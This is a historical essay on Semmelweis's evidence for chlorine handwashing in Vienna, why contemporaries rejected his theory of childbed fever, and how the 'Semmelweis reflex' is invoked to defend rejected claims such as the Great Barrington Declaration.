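# Semmelweis, handwashing and the argument that experts ignore warnings

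## What Semmelweis found in Vienna

In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis (1818–1865), a Hungarian obstetrician at the Vienna General Hospital, made the doctors and medical students of one maternity clinic disinfect their hands. Far fewer of their patients died, but most leading obstetricians rejected his explanation. People still tell the story as a lesson in how experts treat unwelcome evidence, and some apply it to warnings about advanced AI. How far the story supports that lesson depends first on how good his evidence was.

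### The disease and the theories about it

Childbed fever (puerperal fever) is an infection of women shortly after they give birth. It typically set in within three days of delivery, with fever and severe abdominal pain, and was often fatal in nineteenth-century hospitals. Doctors now class it as sepsis caused by bacteria, which unclean hands or instruments commonly carry into the birth canal. The bacterial cause was unknown in the 1840s. Louis Pasteur grew *Streptococcus pyogenes* from a patient's blood about thirty years after Semmelweis's discovery.

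Most physicians on the Continent blamed epidemics on miasma, meaning harmful air or some influence of the atmosphere. Contagionism, the view that childbed fever passes from one patient to another, often through a doctor or midwife, was accepted earlier in the British Isles but was highly controversial elsewhere in Europe, according to Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025) in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*. Physicians normally thought that a disease had many causes at once, some in the air and some in the patient, and anyone who believed this would expect little from removing just one. The epidemiologists Stang, Standl and Poole (2022) reworked all of Semmelweis's figures in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*. Their supplement, *A 21st century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, lists the rival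 causes he discussed, including excess fibrin in the blood, suppressed milk, slow labour, diet, fear and wounded modesty.

The doctors Alexander Gordon, in Aberdeen in 1795, and Oliver Wendell Holmes, in Boston in 1843, had already warned that birth attendants might carry childbed fever. The historian Irvine Loudon (2013), in the James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis' studies of death in childbirth*, therefore calls it "sheer nonsense" that Semmelweis was the first to discover that the disease was contagious. Semmelweis pointed to corpses as another source of infection, and his hospital allowed him to compare women who were exposed to that risk with women who mostly were not.

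### Two clinics, two death rates

The hospital opened its maternity department in 1784, and for the next 39 years the median annual death rate was 0.8%. In 1823 Johann Klein became professor and autopsies became part of medical students' training. The death rate then began to climb, reaching 12.1% in 1842. *Semmelweis and the aetiology of puerperal sepsis 160 years on* (Noakes, Borresen and colleagues, 2007) compares these figures with those of the Dublin Maternity Hospital, where obstetricians did no autopsies before entering the labour wards. The two hospitals had much the same death rate until 1822, after which only Vienna's rose.

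In 1833 the department split into two clinics. At first both trained medical students and midwives, and their death rates did not differ significantly. In October 1840 an imperial decree sent all the medical students to the First Clinic and all the student midwives, who did not attend autopsies, to the Second. From 1841 to 1846, 1,989 of 20,042 women died in the First Clinic (9.9%) and 691 of 17,791 died in the Second (3.9%).

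In 1846, the Second Clinic had 105 maternal deaths in 3,754 births, a rate of 2.8%. At that rate, the First Clinic would have had about 112 deaths in its 4,010 births (4,010 × 105 ÷ 3,754). It had 459, an excess of about 347, or about three quarters of the clinic's deaths that year.

This calculation assumes that the two clinics received similar women. Semmelweis described the admission rules in his 1861 book, *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever*, which the journal *Social Medicine* excerpted in 2008. Admissions switched between the clinics at four each afternoon, except that the First Clinic kept admitting women from Friday to Sunday. The First Clinic therefore admitted women on four days of the week and the Second on three, so a woman's clinic depended mostly on when she went into labour. Loudon calls this an accidental controlled trial.

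The trial was imperfect because women dreaded the First Clinic and tried to arrive on days when the other clinic was admitting. Stang and colleagues suspect that healthier women managed this more often. Semmelweis kept no record of the women's health on admission, so nobody can correct for this. Noakes and colleagues, however, think it improbable that lower-risk women could have delayed labour by a day or two. The clinics had also alternated admissions before 1840 without such a gap appearing, which counts against selection as the main explanation.

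A government committee considered badly washed bed linen and the position of the wards as possible causes of the deaths, according to a journal notice of January 1852, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*. According to Kohn's *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times* (1960), the authorities also accused foreign students of handling patients roughly and restricted their number, but deaths did not fall.

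Semmelweis became Klein's assistant in the First Clinic in July 1846. He ruled out weather and season as causes of the gap because both clinics shared them. He then tried removing two differences between the clinics, but neither change helped. He had women deliver on their sides, as in the Second Clinic, instead of on their backs. He also persuaded the priest who brought the last rites to stop ringing a bell on his way through, in case the sound was frightening patients into illness.

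Semmelweis rejected overcrowding as the cause of the deaths because, in his tables, the death rate did not drop when births were fewest (Sinclair 1909, *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine*). He probably dismissed it too quickly, since Stang and colleagues found that busier months tended to be deadlier in the years after handwashing began. Crowding could still hardly explain the gap between the clinics, because the Second Clinic admitted almost as many women in three days a week as the First did in four.

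Some observations fitted none of the theories. Women whose labour lasted a day or more nearly always died in the First Clinic but suffered no unusual harm in the Second. Women who gave birth in the street on the way to the hospital rarely fell ill.

### Kolletschka's death and chlorine washing

Jakob Kolletschka, the hospital's professor of forensic medicine, died on 13 March 1847 after a student pricked his finger with a knife during an autopsy. Semmelweis returned from Venice a week later and recognised the findings from Kolletschka's own autopsy: inflamed veins and lymph vessels, and inflammation of the membranes around the lungs, heart, abdominal organs and brain. He had seen the same in women who died of childbed fever, and in their newborn babies.

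He inferred that it was the same disease and so had the same cause. In Kolletschka's case the knife had carried matter from a corpse into the blood. Doctors and students went from the autopsy room to examine women in labour, and their hands could have carried the same matter, which Semmelweis called cadaverous particles. The first step of this inference was open to doubt, since illnesses with different causes can leave similar marks in the body. But the inference did explain the odd cases. Semmelweis estimated that a woman whose labour lasted three days in the First Clinic underwent at least thirty internal examinations. A woman who had already delivered in the street was of little use for teaching, so she was rarely examined.

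Hands still smelled of corpses after being washed with soap and water, which convinced Semmelweis that soap left particles behind. From the middle of May 1847 he required everyone to wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining patients, and he later switched to chlorinated lime because it was cheaper. *A 21st century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* reports that five minutes in chlorinated lime leaves about one in 300,000 of the transient bacteria on the hands.

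The First Clinic's figures for that spring and summer, with rates recalculated from the births and deaths, were as follows.

| 1847 | Births | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 305 | 11 | 3.6% |
| April | 312 | 57 | 18.3% |
| May (washing from mid-month) | 294 | 36 | 12.2% |
| June | 268 | 6 | 2.2% |
| July | 250 | 3 | 1.2% |
| August | 264 | 5 | 1.9% |

Semmelweis published no monthly figures for the Second Clinic before 1849, so a month-by-month comparison of the two is impossible.

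Results were worse in the autumn. Twelve women died in September, and Semmelweis blamed students and junior doctors who had neglected the washing. In October a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb lay in the bed where the rounds began. The staff washed with soap alone after examining her, and eleven of the twelve women then giving birth died. In November the clinic admitted a woman with a diseased, discharging knee, and nearly all the patients in her room died. Since her genitals were healthy, Semmelweis concluded that the air had carried matter from her knee to the other patients.

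He now required chlorine washing between patients as well, whenever an examination might have soiled the hands, and isolated patients like the woman with the diseased knee. He also widened his theory to cover any decaying organic matter, from the living or the dead. A strict contagionist would have traced childbed fever only to another case of it, as smallpox comes only from smallpox, but Semmelweis held that the fever could also come from a tumour.

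### How good the evidence was

The yearly figures for both clinics allow a fairer comparison than single months do.

| Year | First Clinic: deaths / births | Rate | Second Clinic: deaths / births | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1846 | 459 / 4,010 | 11.4% | 105 / 3,754 | 2.8% |
| 1847 | 176 / 3,490 | 5.0% | 32 / 3,306 | 1.0% |
| 1848 | 45 / 3,556 | 1.3% | 43 / 3,219 | 1.3% |

Popular accounts often report that the death rate fell from 18% to 1%. The 18% is the rate for April 1847, the worst month of that spring. The 1% is the rate for either July 1847, when three women died, or all of 1848, which would mean comparing a month with a year. EBSCO's *Semmelweis Develops Antiseptic Procedures* reports a fall from 12.14% to 2.38% in barely a month, comparing May with June 1847. Both figures are slightly off (the rates calculated from the tables are 12.2% and 2.2%). Comparing full years gives a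 drop from 11.4% to 1.3%. Over longer periods, Stang and colleagues calculate 11.3% for July 1840 to October 1846 and 2.0% for June 1847 to February 1849, still a fall of more than four fifths.

A fair-minded colleague could have found weaknesses in Semmelweis's evidence. The most awkward is that deaths had already dropped before anyone used chlorine. From November 1846 to March 1847 the First Clinic's death rate was 4.9%, and in February it was 1.9%, lower than in the first full month of washing. Semmelweis explained that Franz Breit, another assistant, had held his post that winter and seldom visited the morgue, and that the students followed Breit's example. Semmelweis came back on 20 March and resumed his morning dissections, and 57 women died in April. He wrote that God alone could count the women he had sent to an early death. His explanation fits the dates well, but he came up with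 it afterwards.

The rate also varied widely from month to month, ranging in 1841 from 0.8% in May to 22.6% in November. From March to September that year, with no chlorine in use, 51 of 1,612 women died, or 3.2%. In the first seven full months of washing, June to December 1847, the rate was 3.0%. Someone who saw only the 1847 results could reasonably have suspected another lucky stretch. Semmelweis did not help his case by writing that the rate in those months was below the Second Clinic's, when the Second Clinic's rate for 1847 was 1.0%. The 1848 results are much harder to attribute to luck, because they cover a full year, including winter, and the First Clinic's rate had not been under 6.9% in any of the six years before washing.

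In bad months before June 1847, the staff moved many sick women from the First Clinic to the general wards, and their deaths went into the general hospital's books. Semmelweis estimated that 60 to 80 of 255 women were transferred in May 1841, the month with the 0.8% rate. The transfers made the old death rate look too low, so the true improvement was probably larger than the tables suggest. Transfers could also have hidden deaths after washing began, but Semmelweis said they had stopped, and Stang and colleagues calculate that it would have taken about 360 hidden deaths to bring the 1848 rate back to that of 1846, which they consider unrealistic.

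Two other things changed besides the washing. Deaths also fell in the Second Clinic, where Semmelweis had introduced nothing. And in March 1848, when none of the First Clinic's 276 patients died, revolution had reached Vienna and the hospital had suspended clinical teaching, so fewer students were examining women. Subtracting the Second Clinic's fall roughly corrects for whatever affected both clinics. Between 1846 and 1848 the death rate fell by 10.2 percentage points in the First Clinic and by 1.5 in the Second, a difference of 8.7. La Rochelle and Julien (2013), in the James Lind Library's *How dramatic were the effects of handwashing on maternal mortality*, estimated that washing lowered the First Clinic's rate by nearly the same amount, 8.9 points, or about one death fewer for every eleven women. They used a model of the clinic's monthly rates that allows for seasons and for the tendency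 of bad months to follow bad months.

Chlorine washing therefore prevented deaths, probably several hundred a year in a clinic of that size, but why it worked was a separate question. Semmelweis had never isolated the matter he blamed, and corpses could not be the only cause of the disease, because in 1842 the Second Clinic, whose students did no autopsies, lost 202 of 2,659 women (7.6%). Noakes and colleagues add that his theory did not explain why women who gave birth outside hospital also caught the disease, or why the cancer patient and the patient with the diseased knee had not caught it themselves. Semmelweis nevertheless came to believe that every case of childbed fever, without exception, came from decaying organic matter entering the body. The success of the washing could not show whether he was right, because chlorine kills bacteria whether or not they come from decaying matter.

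## Why his colleagues rejected the explanation

Semmelweis asked other doctors to believe a theory about what caused childbed fever and to adopt a practice that prevented it. Carl Braun, who succeeded him in the First Clinic, attacked the theory for years but appears to have kept up the chlorine washing. Popular accounts often treat the rejection of the theory as a rejection of the practice too.

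### Who accepted what

Three of Vienna's leading younger professors backed Semmelweis. Ferdinand von Hebra, a founder of dermatology, announced the discovery in a Viennese medical journal in December 1847 and wrote about it again in April 1848, comparing it to Jenner's smallpox vaccine. Josef Skoda, a specialist in chest diseases, lectured on it at the Academy of Sciences in October 1849. The pathologist Karl von Rokitansky joined Skoda in asking the hospital to renew Semmelweis's appointment. Abroad, Gustav Michaelis, director of the maternity hospital in Kiel, was convinced. Schreiner (2020) writes in *Ignaz Semmelweis* that Michaelis killed himself in 1848 after concluding that he had caused many women's deaths, including his cousin's.

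Semmelweis had supporters, but their support was limited. Jadraque and Carter's *What happened at Vienna’s Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis’s contract as Assistant* (2017) points out that after he left Vienna, neither Skoda nor Rokitansky ever mentioned him in lectures or published work, even when discussing childbed fever. Carter's *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the rise of germ theory* found that nearly everyone who responded to Semmelweis, including his supporters, rejected his single-cause theory.

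Semmelweis's superior, Johann Klein, opposed him. In Kohn's strongly partisan account, Klein stopped the supply of chlorinated lime to the wards, supposedly because of its cost, after which Semmelweis paid for the lime himself. Klein also told students that they need not follow Semmelweis's orders, in the same account. Klein's papers in the Austrian archives give a more respectable reason. According to *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020), he argued that a fall in deaths after the washing began did not prove that the washing had caused it.

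### Whether Vienna gave up the washing

Semmelweis lost his post in March 1849. He later wrote that Braun had abandoned handwashing, but Braun wrote that he had enforced it very strictly between 1849 and 1852, even in the Second Clinic.

The death figures favour Braun. Jadraque and Carter calculated that 142 of 6,495 women (2.2%) died in the First Clinic during the 22 months in which Semmelweis supervised the washing. From April 1849 to December 1853, under Braun, 66 more women died than would have died at that rate. If the death rate had returned to its 1846 level, the excess would have been about 2,200. Jadraque and Carter put the 1846 rate at 13.7%, but Semmelweis's yearly table gives 11.4%. At that lower rate, the excess would still have been about 1,800.

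Lynøe and colleagues write instead that the clinic continued the washing only half-heartedly, and they report a death rate of 9.1% in 1854. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Jadraque and Carter's figures stop at the end of 1853, the year Braun left the post. The clinic probably kept washing until at least then, but the low death rates in the good years may not have been due to washing alone, since Braun also barred students from examining women on any day they had touched a corpse. The cause of the deaths in 1854 remains unclear, and one bad year does not prove that the staff had stopped washing.

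There is less evidence from other hospitals. Lynøe and colleagues say that many European doctors adopted the washing while rejecting the theory, and Schreiner says that some of Semmelweis's open opponents used his methods privately, but neither gives a count.

### Doubts about the evidence

Other doctors shared Klein's objection. Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg who had watched the washing begin, published the First Clinic's yearly figures in April 1849. They showed between 238 and 521 deaths a year before the washing and 45 in 1848. In 1850 the *Gazette médicale de Paris* replied that the fall "could be due to a completely different circumstance", because epidemics of childbed fever came and went unpredictably. Carl Levy, an obstetrics professor in Copenhagen, had attributed the fall to chance fluctuation. Even a sympathetic doctor, writing to Michaelis in December 1847,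 would say only that deaths had fallen after the washing began, not that the washing was the cause.

This objection was fair at the end of 1847, since the clinic's death rate had often swung widely before. Hebra had also weakened the case by announcing a fall from 18% to 2.45%. Kadar and Croft point out that he took his "before" figure from April and May 1847 and left out the previous three months, when few women had died.

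The objection that an epidemic had simply died down was much weaker by 1849. The end of an epidemic should have helped both clinics about equally, but between 1846 and 1848 the death rate fell to about a ninth of its former level in the First Clinic and to about half in the Second. Klein could have checked both rates in the hospital's records.

Both clinics shared the same weather, but a believer in miasma could still explain why their death rates differed. Eduard Lumpe, a former assistant at the hospital, thought that an influence in the general atmosphere might act together with a local miasma in particular wards. Scholl (2012), in *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case*, uses Lumpe's view to show that atmospheric theories were harder to refute than modern retellings suggest. However, Wieger's article contained good evidence against a miasma in the wards. The authorities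 had once made the two clinics exchange wards, and the high death rate had moved with the First Clinic to its new rooms.

Levy also doubted that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could kill anyone. Kolletschka's death from a pricked finger was an obvious counterexample, but nobody could explain how so little matter did so much harm. Semmelweis tried to fill this gap with animal experiments. In 1849 he put infected matter into the birth canals of nine rabbits that had just given birth, and seven showed damage like that in women who had died of childbed fever. Critics objected that he had stopped the experiment early. Wieger, who believed the theory, had failed to infect any rabbits. The physiologist Ernst Brücke repeated the work in 1850 and got ambiguous results. He advised Semmelweis to continue the clinical trial instead, but by then Semmelweis no longer had a clinic.

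### Corpses and contagion

Many historians have blamed the friends who spoke for Semmelweis. In his lecture, Skoda named only corpses as the source of the disease, so an outbreak in a hospital without autopsies seemed to refute the theory. The objection was sound against Skoda's version, but Semmelweis could already answer it, because the cancer patient and the woman with the diseased knee had led him to widen the theory in the autumn of 1847.

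Kadar and Croft doubt that the misunderstanding explains the rejection. Hebra's first notice had mentioned sources other than corpses. Wieger's article, published six months before Skoda's lecture, described a midwife who had infected many women by washing them with the same dirty sponge. Semmelweis also found that some apparent counterexamples fit his explanation. Doctors in Pest told him of an outbreak at St Rochus Hospital, which had no medical students. He went there and found that the surgeon in charge of the maternity patients also carried out the hospital's autopsies.

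Rudolf Virchow, the most famous pathologist in Germany, offered himself as a counterexample. He said he had handled corpses daily for years while treating women in childbirth, with excellent results. One doctor's experience could not outweigh the evidence from thousands of births in Vienna, especially when he gave no figures and did not say how he cleaned his hands.

British doctors had different reasons for doubt. Many already accepted contagionism and took precautions against carrying the disease between patients, so advice about clean hands was hardly new to them. When Charles Routh, a former student of Semmelweis's, described the discovery to a London medical society in November 1848, a listener objected that he had ignored the damp, dirty and badly ventilated hospital. Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, quotes the exchange in a 2004 essay in *The New York Review of Books*. Poor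 ventilation might partly explain a difference between Vienna and London, but not one between two clinics in the same hospital.

In a lecture in May 1850, Semmelweis in turn rejected the British contagionists' view. He argued that childbed fever was not contagious in the way smallpox was, because a patient could pass it on only if her illness produced decaying matter. The British were closer to the truth on this point, since a patient's bacteria can infect others even when nothing is visibly decaying. The disagreement mattered less in practice, because Semmelweis already required washing between patients and both theories gave doctors a reason to do it.

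### One cause for every case

Critics' best reason for doubt was Semmelweis's claim that childbed fever had a single cause. Braun listed thirty possible causes, and infection from corpses was number 28. But he gave it nearly a third of his discussion and accepted that chlorine washing could help against it. He rejected only the claim that none of the others caused the disease.

Jadraque and Carter explain why that claim seemed so strange. Physicians usually defined a disease by its symptoms or by the changes it left in the body, so one disease could have several causes. Semmelweis instead defined childbed fever as a fever caused by absorbing decaying animal matter, which made decaying matter the cause of every case by definition. If a woman had the usual symptoms but had absorbed no such matter, he could say she did not have childbed fever. One early critic dismissed the theory as a verbal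 trick.

Semmelweis also had to account for the women who still died even when staff washed their hands carefully. He said some infected themselves, when tissue crushed during labour or fragments of the placenta decayed inside them. He had almost no direct evidence for this, and the claim made his theory very hard to test, because he could attribute any unexplained death to decay that nobody had seen.

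Later medicine partly vindicated Semmelweis. Bacteriologists showed that a disease could have a necessary cause, one without which it never occurs, even when other conditions affect who falls ill. This was closer to his view than to Braun's list of thirty causes. But the necessary cause was bacteria, not decaying matter as he had believed, and nobody in the 1850s could have known that. Austrian experts were still arguing about Semmelweis's theory in the mid-1870s, according to *Antiseptics leave the Clinic*, a history of antiseptic midwifery in Austria, and by then they also disputed Braun's list.

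Semmelweis could have replied to Braun that the washing was worth doing however many causes childbed fever had. Lynøe and colleagues think he would have done better to present the washing as a "black box", a procedure with a measured result but no explanation. Braun's conduct supports their view, since he used the washing without accepting Semmelweis's explanation.

### Pride, politics and silence

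Doctors also had personal reasons to resist. If Semmelweis was right, they had killed many of their own patients, and student midwives had been safer attendants than physicians. Klein had more to lose than most, because he had brought autopsies into the students' training. Lynøe and colleagues think these reasons mattered a great deal. This is plausible, but they are inferring motives, and wounded pride cannot explain why Braun accepted that doctors could carry the disease from corpses.

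The evidence that hospital politics played a part is better. The historian Erna Lesky searched the Austrian archives and found that the dispute over Semmelweis had become part of a struggle over who should run the medical faculty. In *Semmelweis Ignác Fülöp és a bécsi orvosi iskola*, she dates this to January 1849. Skoda led the professors who wanted the faculty to govern itself. Anton von Rosas led the conservatives, including Klein, and Lesky considers Rosas the real leader of the resistance to Semmelweis. When Skoda persuaded the faculty to appoint a commission on the washing, it left Klein out. Klein protested, the ministry intervened, and the commission never began its work. An independent inquiry might have settled whether the washing worked, so Skoda's support may have done Semmelweis as much harm as good.

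Claims that his enemies punished him for his nationality or his politics are weaker. Revolution broke out in Vienna and Hungary in 1848, and Horton describes Semmelweis lecturing in the uniform of the revolutionary student legion. The surgeon and historian Sherwin Nuland had also portrayed him as a participant, but conceded in *Orvostörténeti közlemények 89-91* (1980), a Hungarian journal of medical history, that there was no definite evidence he took part. On nationality, Rosas was himself born in Hungary. Horton also suggested that anti-Semitism played a part. Nuland answered in The New York Review of Books that parish registers show the family was Catholic as far back as 1670.

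Semmelweis made his explanation easier to reject by publishing almost nothing about it for years. He gave his first public lecture on the discovery in May 1850, three years after the handwashing began. That October he left Vienna abruptly, offended by a teaching post that allowed him to demonstrate only on a mannequin. His first paper on the subject appeared in 1858 and his book in 1861. He explained in the preface that he disliked controversy and had trusted that the truth would become known in time.

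The delay kept his full argument and tables from other doctors, but the main result was available much earlier. Lynøe and colleagues say the 1848 figures were not published until 1861, but Kadar and Croft show that Wieger printed them in 1849. Horton adds that scientists of the time often announced findings by letter, and that Semmelweis's students wrote to several leading obstetricians. Nuland replied that there is no evidence Semmelweis wrote any of the letters himself.

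When he did turn on his critics, in open letters in 1861 and 1862, he called professors of obstetrics murderers and told Friedrich Scanzoni of Würzburg that history should remember him as a "medical Nero". He wrote to another professor that he would, if he could, remove every professor of obstetrics who still believed in epidemics, because a few dozen careers counted for nothing against thousands of lives. The letters probably hardened opinion against him, but they cannot have caused a rejection that had begun more than a decade earlier.

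### The historians' dispute

The older, heroic account blames Semmelweis's opponents. Sinclair wrote the classic English version, and an admiring review of his biography, *Semmelweiss* (1910), refers to "official prejudice and professional jealousy". Even this reviewer deeply regretted that Semmelweis had not published more widely. The heroic account is right that Klein obstructed him, but it treats the scientific objections as little more than excuses.

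Nuland shifted the blame to Semmelweis in a 1979 article and in his book *The Doctors' Plague*. He called Semmelweis "a major contributor to his own personal and scientific downfall" and described him as a stubborn man who deserted his allies and refused to do the experiments that would have proved his case. Nuland thought that a microscope would have shown Semmelweis bacteria in the pus of dead patients. However, the hospital had no microscope powerful enough until about 1865. Seeing bacteria also would not have proved that they caused the disease, because most scientists then thought that illness produced them.

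Kadar (2019), in *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis*, calls the attack on Semmelweis's character itself a myth. He argues that leading obstetricians rejected the theory because it conflicted with every existing one, and that faculty politics turned Klein against Semmelweis. The little evidence we have about Semmelweis's manner in Vienna supports Kadar. Jadraque and Carter cite a fellow student who remembered him as "a jolly companion" and two colleagues who called him genial. They also cite his biographer Theodore Obenchain, who dates the first signs of mental illness to between 1857 and 1860. Nuland's charge that Semmelweis failed to publish is better supported than Nuland's portrait of an arrogant man who drove everyone away.

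Philosophers have debated Semmelweis's reasoning rather than his temper. Many treat it as a model of good scientific inference, which makes it puzzling that his contemporaries were not persuaded. Tulodziecki (2013), in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, argues that there is no puzzle because he reasoned less well than philosophers suppose. She suggests that colleagues distrusted his final theory because he had already announced two others, each supposedly identifying the only cause of childbed fever. Kadar and Croft reply that he never published the earlier versions, and the sequence of publications supports their claim. Tulodziecki's broader point still holds, because the theory he did publish was circular and relied on self-infection that he could not demonstrate.

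In the most recent exchange, the philosopher Zuzana Parusniková argued in 2023 that Semmelweis's single-cause theory and poor communication had turned colleagues against him. Lynøe and colleagues replied in 2025 that Hebra's early announcement did more damage. It left Europe's obstetricians to judge an immature theory by the 1847 results, which looked like ordinary variation and included the period when the cancer patient's infection had spread through the ward. They believe the 1848 figures would have been much more persuasive. They also blame deference to eminent men. One of them, Niklas Juth, calls the resistance "eminence-based, rather than evidence-based" in Klingvall's *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?*

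The Paris editorial counts against their argument about timing, because it was written with the 1848 figures at hand and still suggested that something other than the washing might explain the fall in deaths. Waiting a year would have given Semmelweis a better case, but at least some of his critics wanted a kind of proof that death rates from one hospital could not provide.

### Doubting the theory and refusing the washing

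Both sides in this dispute are right about something, partly because they are often explaining different decisions, one to reject Semmelweis's theory and the other to reject handwashing. A careful doctor in 1850 had good reasons to doubt that decaying matter caused every case of childbed fever. Those reasons did not justify ignoring handwashing, which could work even if the theory was false.

In his notices, Hebra had asked the directors of maternity hospitals to report their own results, whether or not they confirmed the discovery. Kadar and Croft know of no response to either notice, while Lynøe and colleagues describe mostly negative responses and give Levy's as the typical example. In his reply, Levy criticized the Vienna results rather than reporting a trial of his own. A trial required chlorinated lime, some of the staff's time and a count of deaths. The solution was unpleasant for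 the skin, and many doctors thought the washing a waste of time, but these drawbacks were small compared with the possible benefit.

Suppose a director thought the Vienna result had only a one in ten chance of being real. If it was real, handwashing would prevent about one death for every eleven women in a clinic like Semmelweis's. With 3,500 births a year, the director could expect to save about 32 lives a year (3,500 ÷ 11 ÷ 10). A hospital with fewer deaths had less to gain, but it could still have tried handwashing for a few months and compared its figures. The Paris editors were entitled to say that one hospital's figures did not prove the theory, but that uncertainty was a reason for any hospital where many women were dying to test handwashing.

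## How the story became an argument for rejected ideas

Semmelweis died in 1865, two weeks after his wife and his old ally Hebra had him committed to an asylum. Attendants beat him and a wound became infected, according to the medical article *Dr. Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis*. After bacteriologists showed that microbes cause childbed fever, people came to see him as a prophet destroyed by his own profession.

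Hungary helped to spread this picture. *Expert Skeptics Suckered Again* (Sutton, 2017) reports a lecture by Benedek Varga, director of the Semmelweis museum in Budapest. Varga argued that Hungary in the late nineteenth century wanted a scientific hero to help establish itself as a modern state, and paid for monuments and for favourable articles in Western medical journals. Sutton's blog post contains errors, such as putting the asylum in Venice, but it casts reasonable doubt on the popular belief that rejection drove Semmelweis mad. After leaving Vienna, he became a chief obstetrician in Budapest, kept death rates low, married and earned well. Later writers have blamed his illness on syphilis or Alzheimer's disease.

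### The origin of the "Semmelweis reflex"

The Semmelweis reflex is a modern name for rejecting new evidence automatically because it contradicts established belief. Boing Boing's *The doctor who proved handwashing saves lives was locked in an asylum* credits the name to the American writer Robert Anton Wilson, as many accounts do, but the evidence for this is thin. The term appears in *The Game of Life* (1979), in which Timothy Leary, a psychologist best known for promoting LSD, interprets the Tarot cards as a coded forecast of human evolution. The book's imaginary "Galactic Dictionary" defines the reflex as "Mob behavior found among primates and larval hominids on undeveloped planets" that punishes important scientific discoveries. The credits list Leary as the writer and Wilson for the "Historical and Scholarly Scripts". Wilson may well have written the dictionary entry, but it is unsigned,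 and someone else may have used the phrase before 1979.

The entry is a joke, but Leary also used the term seriously. He suggested that the reflex might explain why chemists had ridiculed John Newlands, who arranged the elements in repeating groups of eight, and he said that the Tarot had repeatedly provoked it. Newlands was partly right, since chemists soon adopted a periodic table, but nobody has shown that the Tarot forecasts evolution. Leary was therefore already using the term to defend a rejected idea in the book that people usually cite as its source.

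The entry's definition also assumes what such a defender needs to prove. If the reflex means punishing a real discovery, nobody can identify a case of it without first knowing that the rejected claim is true. The modern definition drops this condition, but it applies only when critics rejected the evidence because it contradicted their beliefs, so using it requires knowing their motives. Semmelweis's critics gave several other reasons, some of them good.

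The Semmelweis reflex is a label for a pattern that people saw in one story, usually told in a simplified version. No experiment established it, but later writers often treat it as an established fact about people. *Dr. Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis* calls it "a critical aspect of human behavior", and Homola (2018), in *Introduction to discoverology*, cites an online encyclopedia for it.

Psychologists have, however, tested two related tendencies. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. In a typical experiment on belief perseverance, people receive scores on a task, learn that the experimenter invented the scores, and still judge their own ability by them. These findings make it plausible that some doctors kept believing in miasma for poor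 reasons, and just as plausible that a lone discoverer will hold on to a mistake, as Semmelweis did when he insisted that all childbed fever came from decaying matter. Since both sides of a dispute are prone to these biases, we cannot use them to decide which side is right.

### The Great Barrington Declaration

Jay Bhattacharya, Martin Kulldorff and Sunetra Gupta issued the Great Barrington Declaration on 4 October 2020, about two months before the first COVID-19 vaccines reached American health workers. They proposed lifting general restrictions and letting the virus spread among people at low risk, while giving "focused protection" to the old and the ill. They expected the infections to produce herd immunity, the point at which enough people are immune that an epidemic can no longer grow.

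Edward Livingston, a professor of surgery and former deputy editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, defended them around the start of 2025 in *The Semmelweis Effect and The Great Barrington Declaration*, published in Sensible Medicine. By then Donald Trump had nominated Bhattacharya to direct the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Livingston called Bhattacharya "a modern day Semmelweis".

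He argued that the declaration followed from what doctors already knew. A 2012 textbook had described SARS, a disease caused by a related virus, as milder in children and more dangerous to people over 50 and those with chronic illnesses. He thought officials should have based their policy on this knowledge and calmed the public, as they eventually had with AIDS. Instead Anthony Fauci, a leading NIH official, called the declaration "total nonsense", and his colleague Francis Collins dismissed it as "a fringe component of epidemiology".

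Livingston listed other outsiders whom experts had rejected. One was Erich Mühe, a German surgeon who began removing gall bladders through small incisions in 1985. Another was Barry Marshall, who argued that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. Livingston concluded that the declaration's authors "were correct", and that experts should answer contrary ideas with reasons the public can follow instead of relying on their own authority.

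The cancer surgeon David Gorski replied on Science-Based Medicine, a blog that criticises what its writers consider pseudoscience. He calls Livingston's argument the Semmelweis gambit, which means defending a rejected claim by comparing the person who made it to Semmelweis. Gorski had long called this the Galileo gambit, but came to think Semmelweis was a better fit because the objections to Galileo were mainly religious.

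Gorski first disputes Livingston's history. Livingston wrote that the experts of the 1840s condemned Semmelweis "as a heretic". But after Semmelweis lectured to the Medical Society of Vienna in 1850, its first secretary, Heinrich Herzfelder, wrote that his solution "can be considered a triumph of medical research". Livingston also wrote that Semmelweis spent the twenty years after his discovery trying to persuade obstetricians, but Semmelweis did not publish his first paper on the subject until eleven years after the discovery.

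Several of Livingston's other examples are weak too. Marshall and his colleague Robin Warren reported their bacterium in 1983. By 1992, Gorski points out, several studies had confirmed that it caused ulcers and doctors were rapidly changing their treatment, which is fast for medicine. Surgeons took up the new gall-bladder operation before trials had properly tested its safety. Livingston also cites the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wrongly denied that smoking causes lung cancer. But Fisher was the dissenter in that dispute, since by the late 1950s few other scientists still doubted the link.

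Gorski's main objection is that Livingston never mentions the declaration's central idea, reaching herd immunity through mass infection. According to Gorski, its authors promised this within three to six months. Critics had already replied in 2020, in the John Snow Memorandum, that immunity from infection would not last long enough. The Delta and Omicron variants later infected many people who had already had the disease, which supports the critics.

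In remarks that Gorski quotes, Livingston treats immunity as the less important issue and says that lockdowns did enormous damage to businesses and schools. He may be right about the damage, but someone can believe that lockdowns did too much harm and still think the forecast of herd immunity was wrong, much as Braun used chlorine washing while rejecting Semmelweis's theory. The harm from lockdowns therefore does not vindicate the declaration as a whole. Livingston has a stronger case when he complains about the officials' tone, though Gorski's is little better, since he calls the declaration "propaganda". But the critics' rudeness does not make them wrong, and the memorandum had given reasons.

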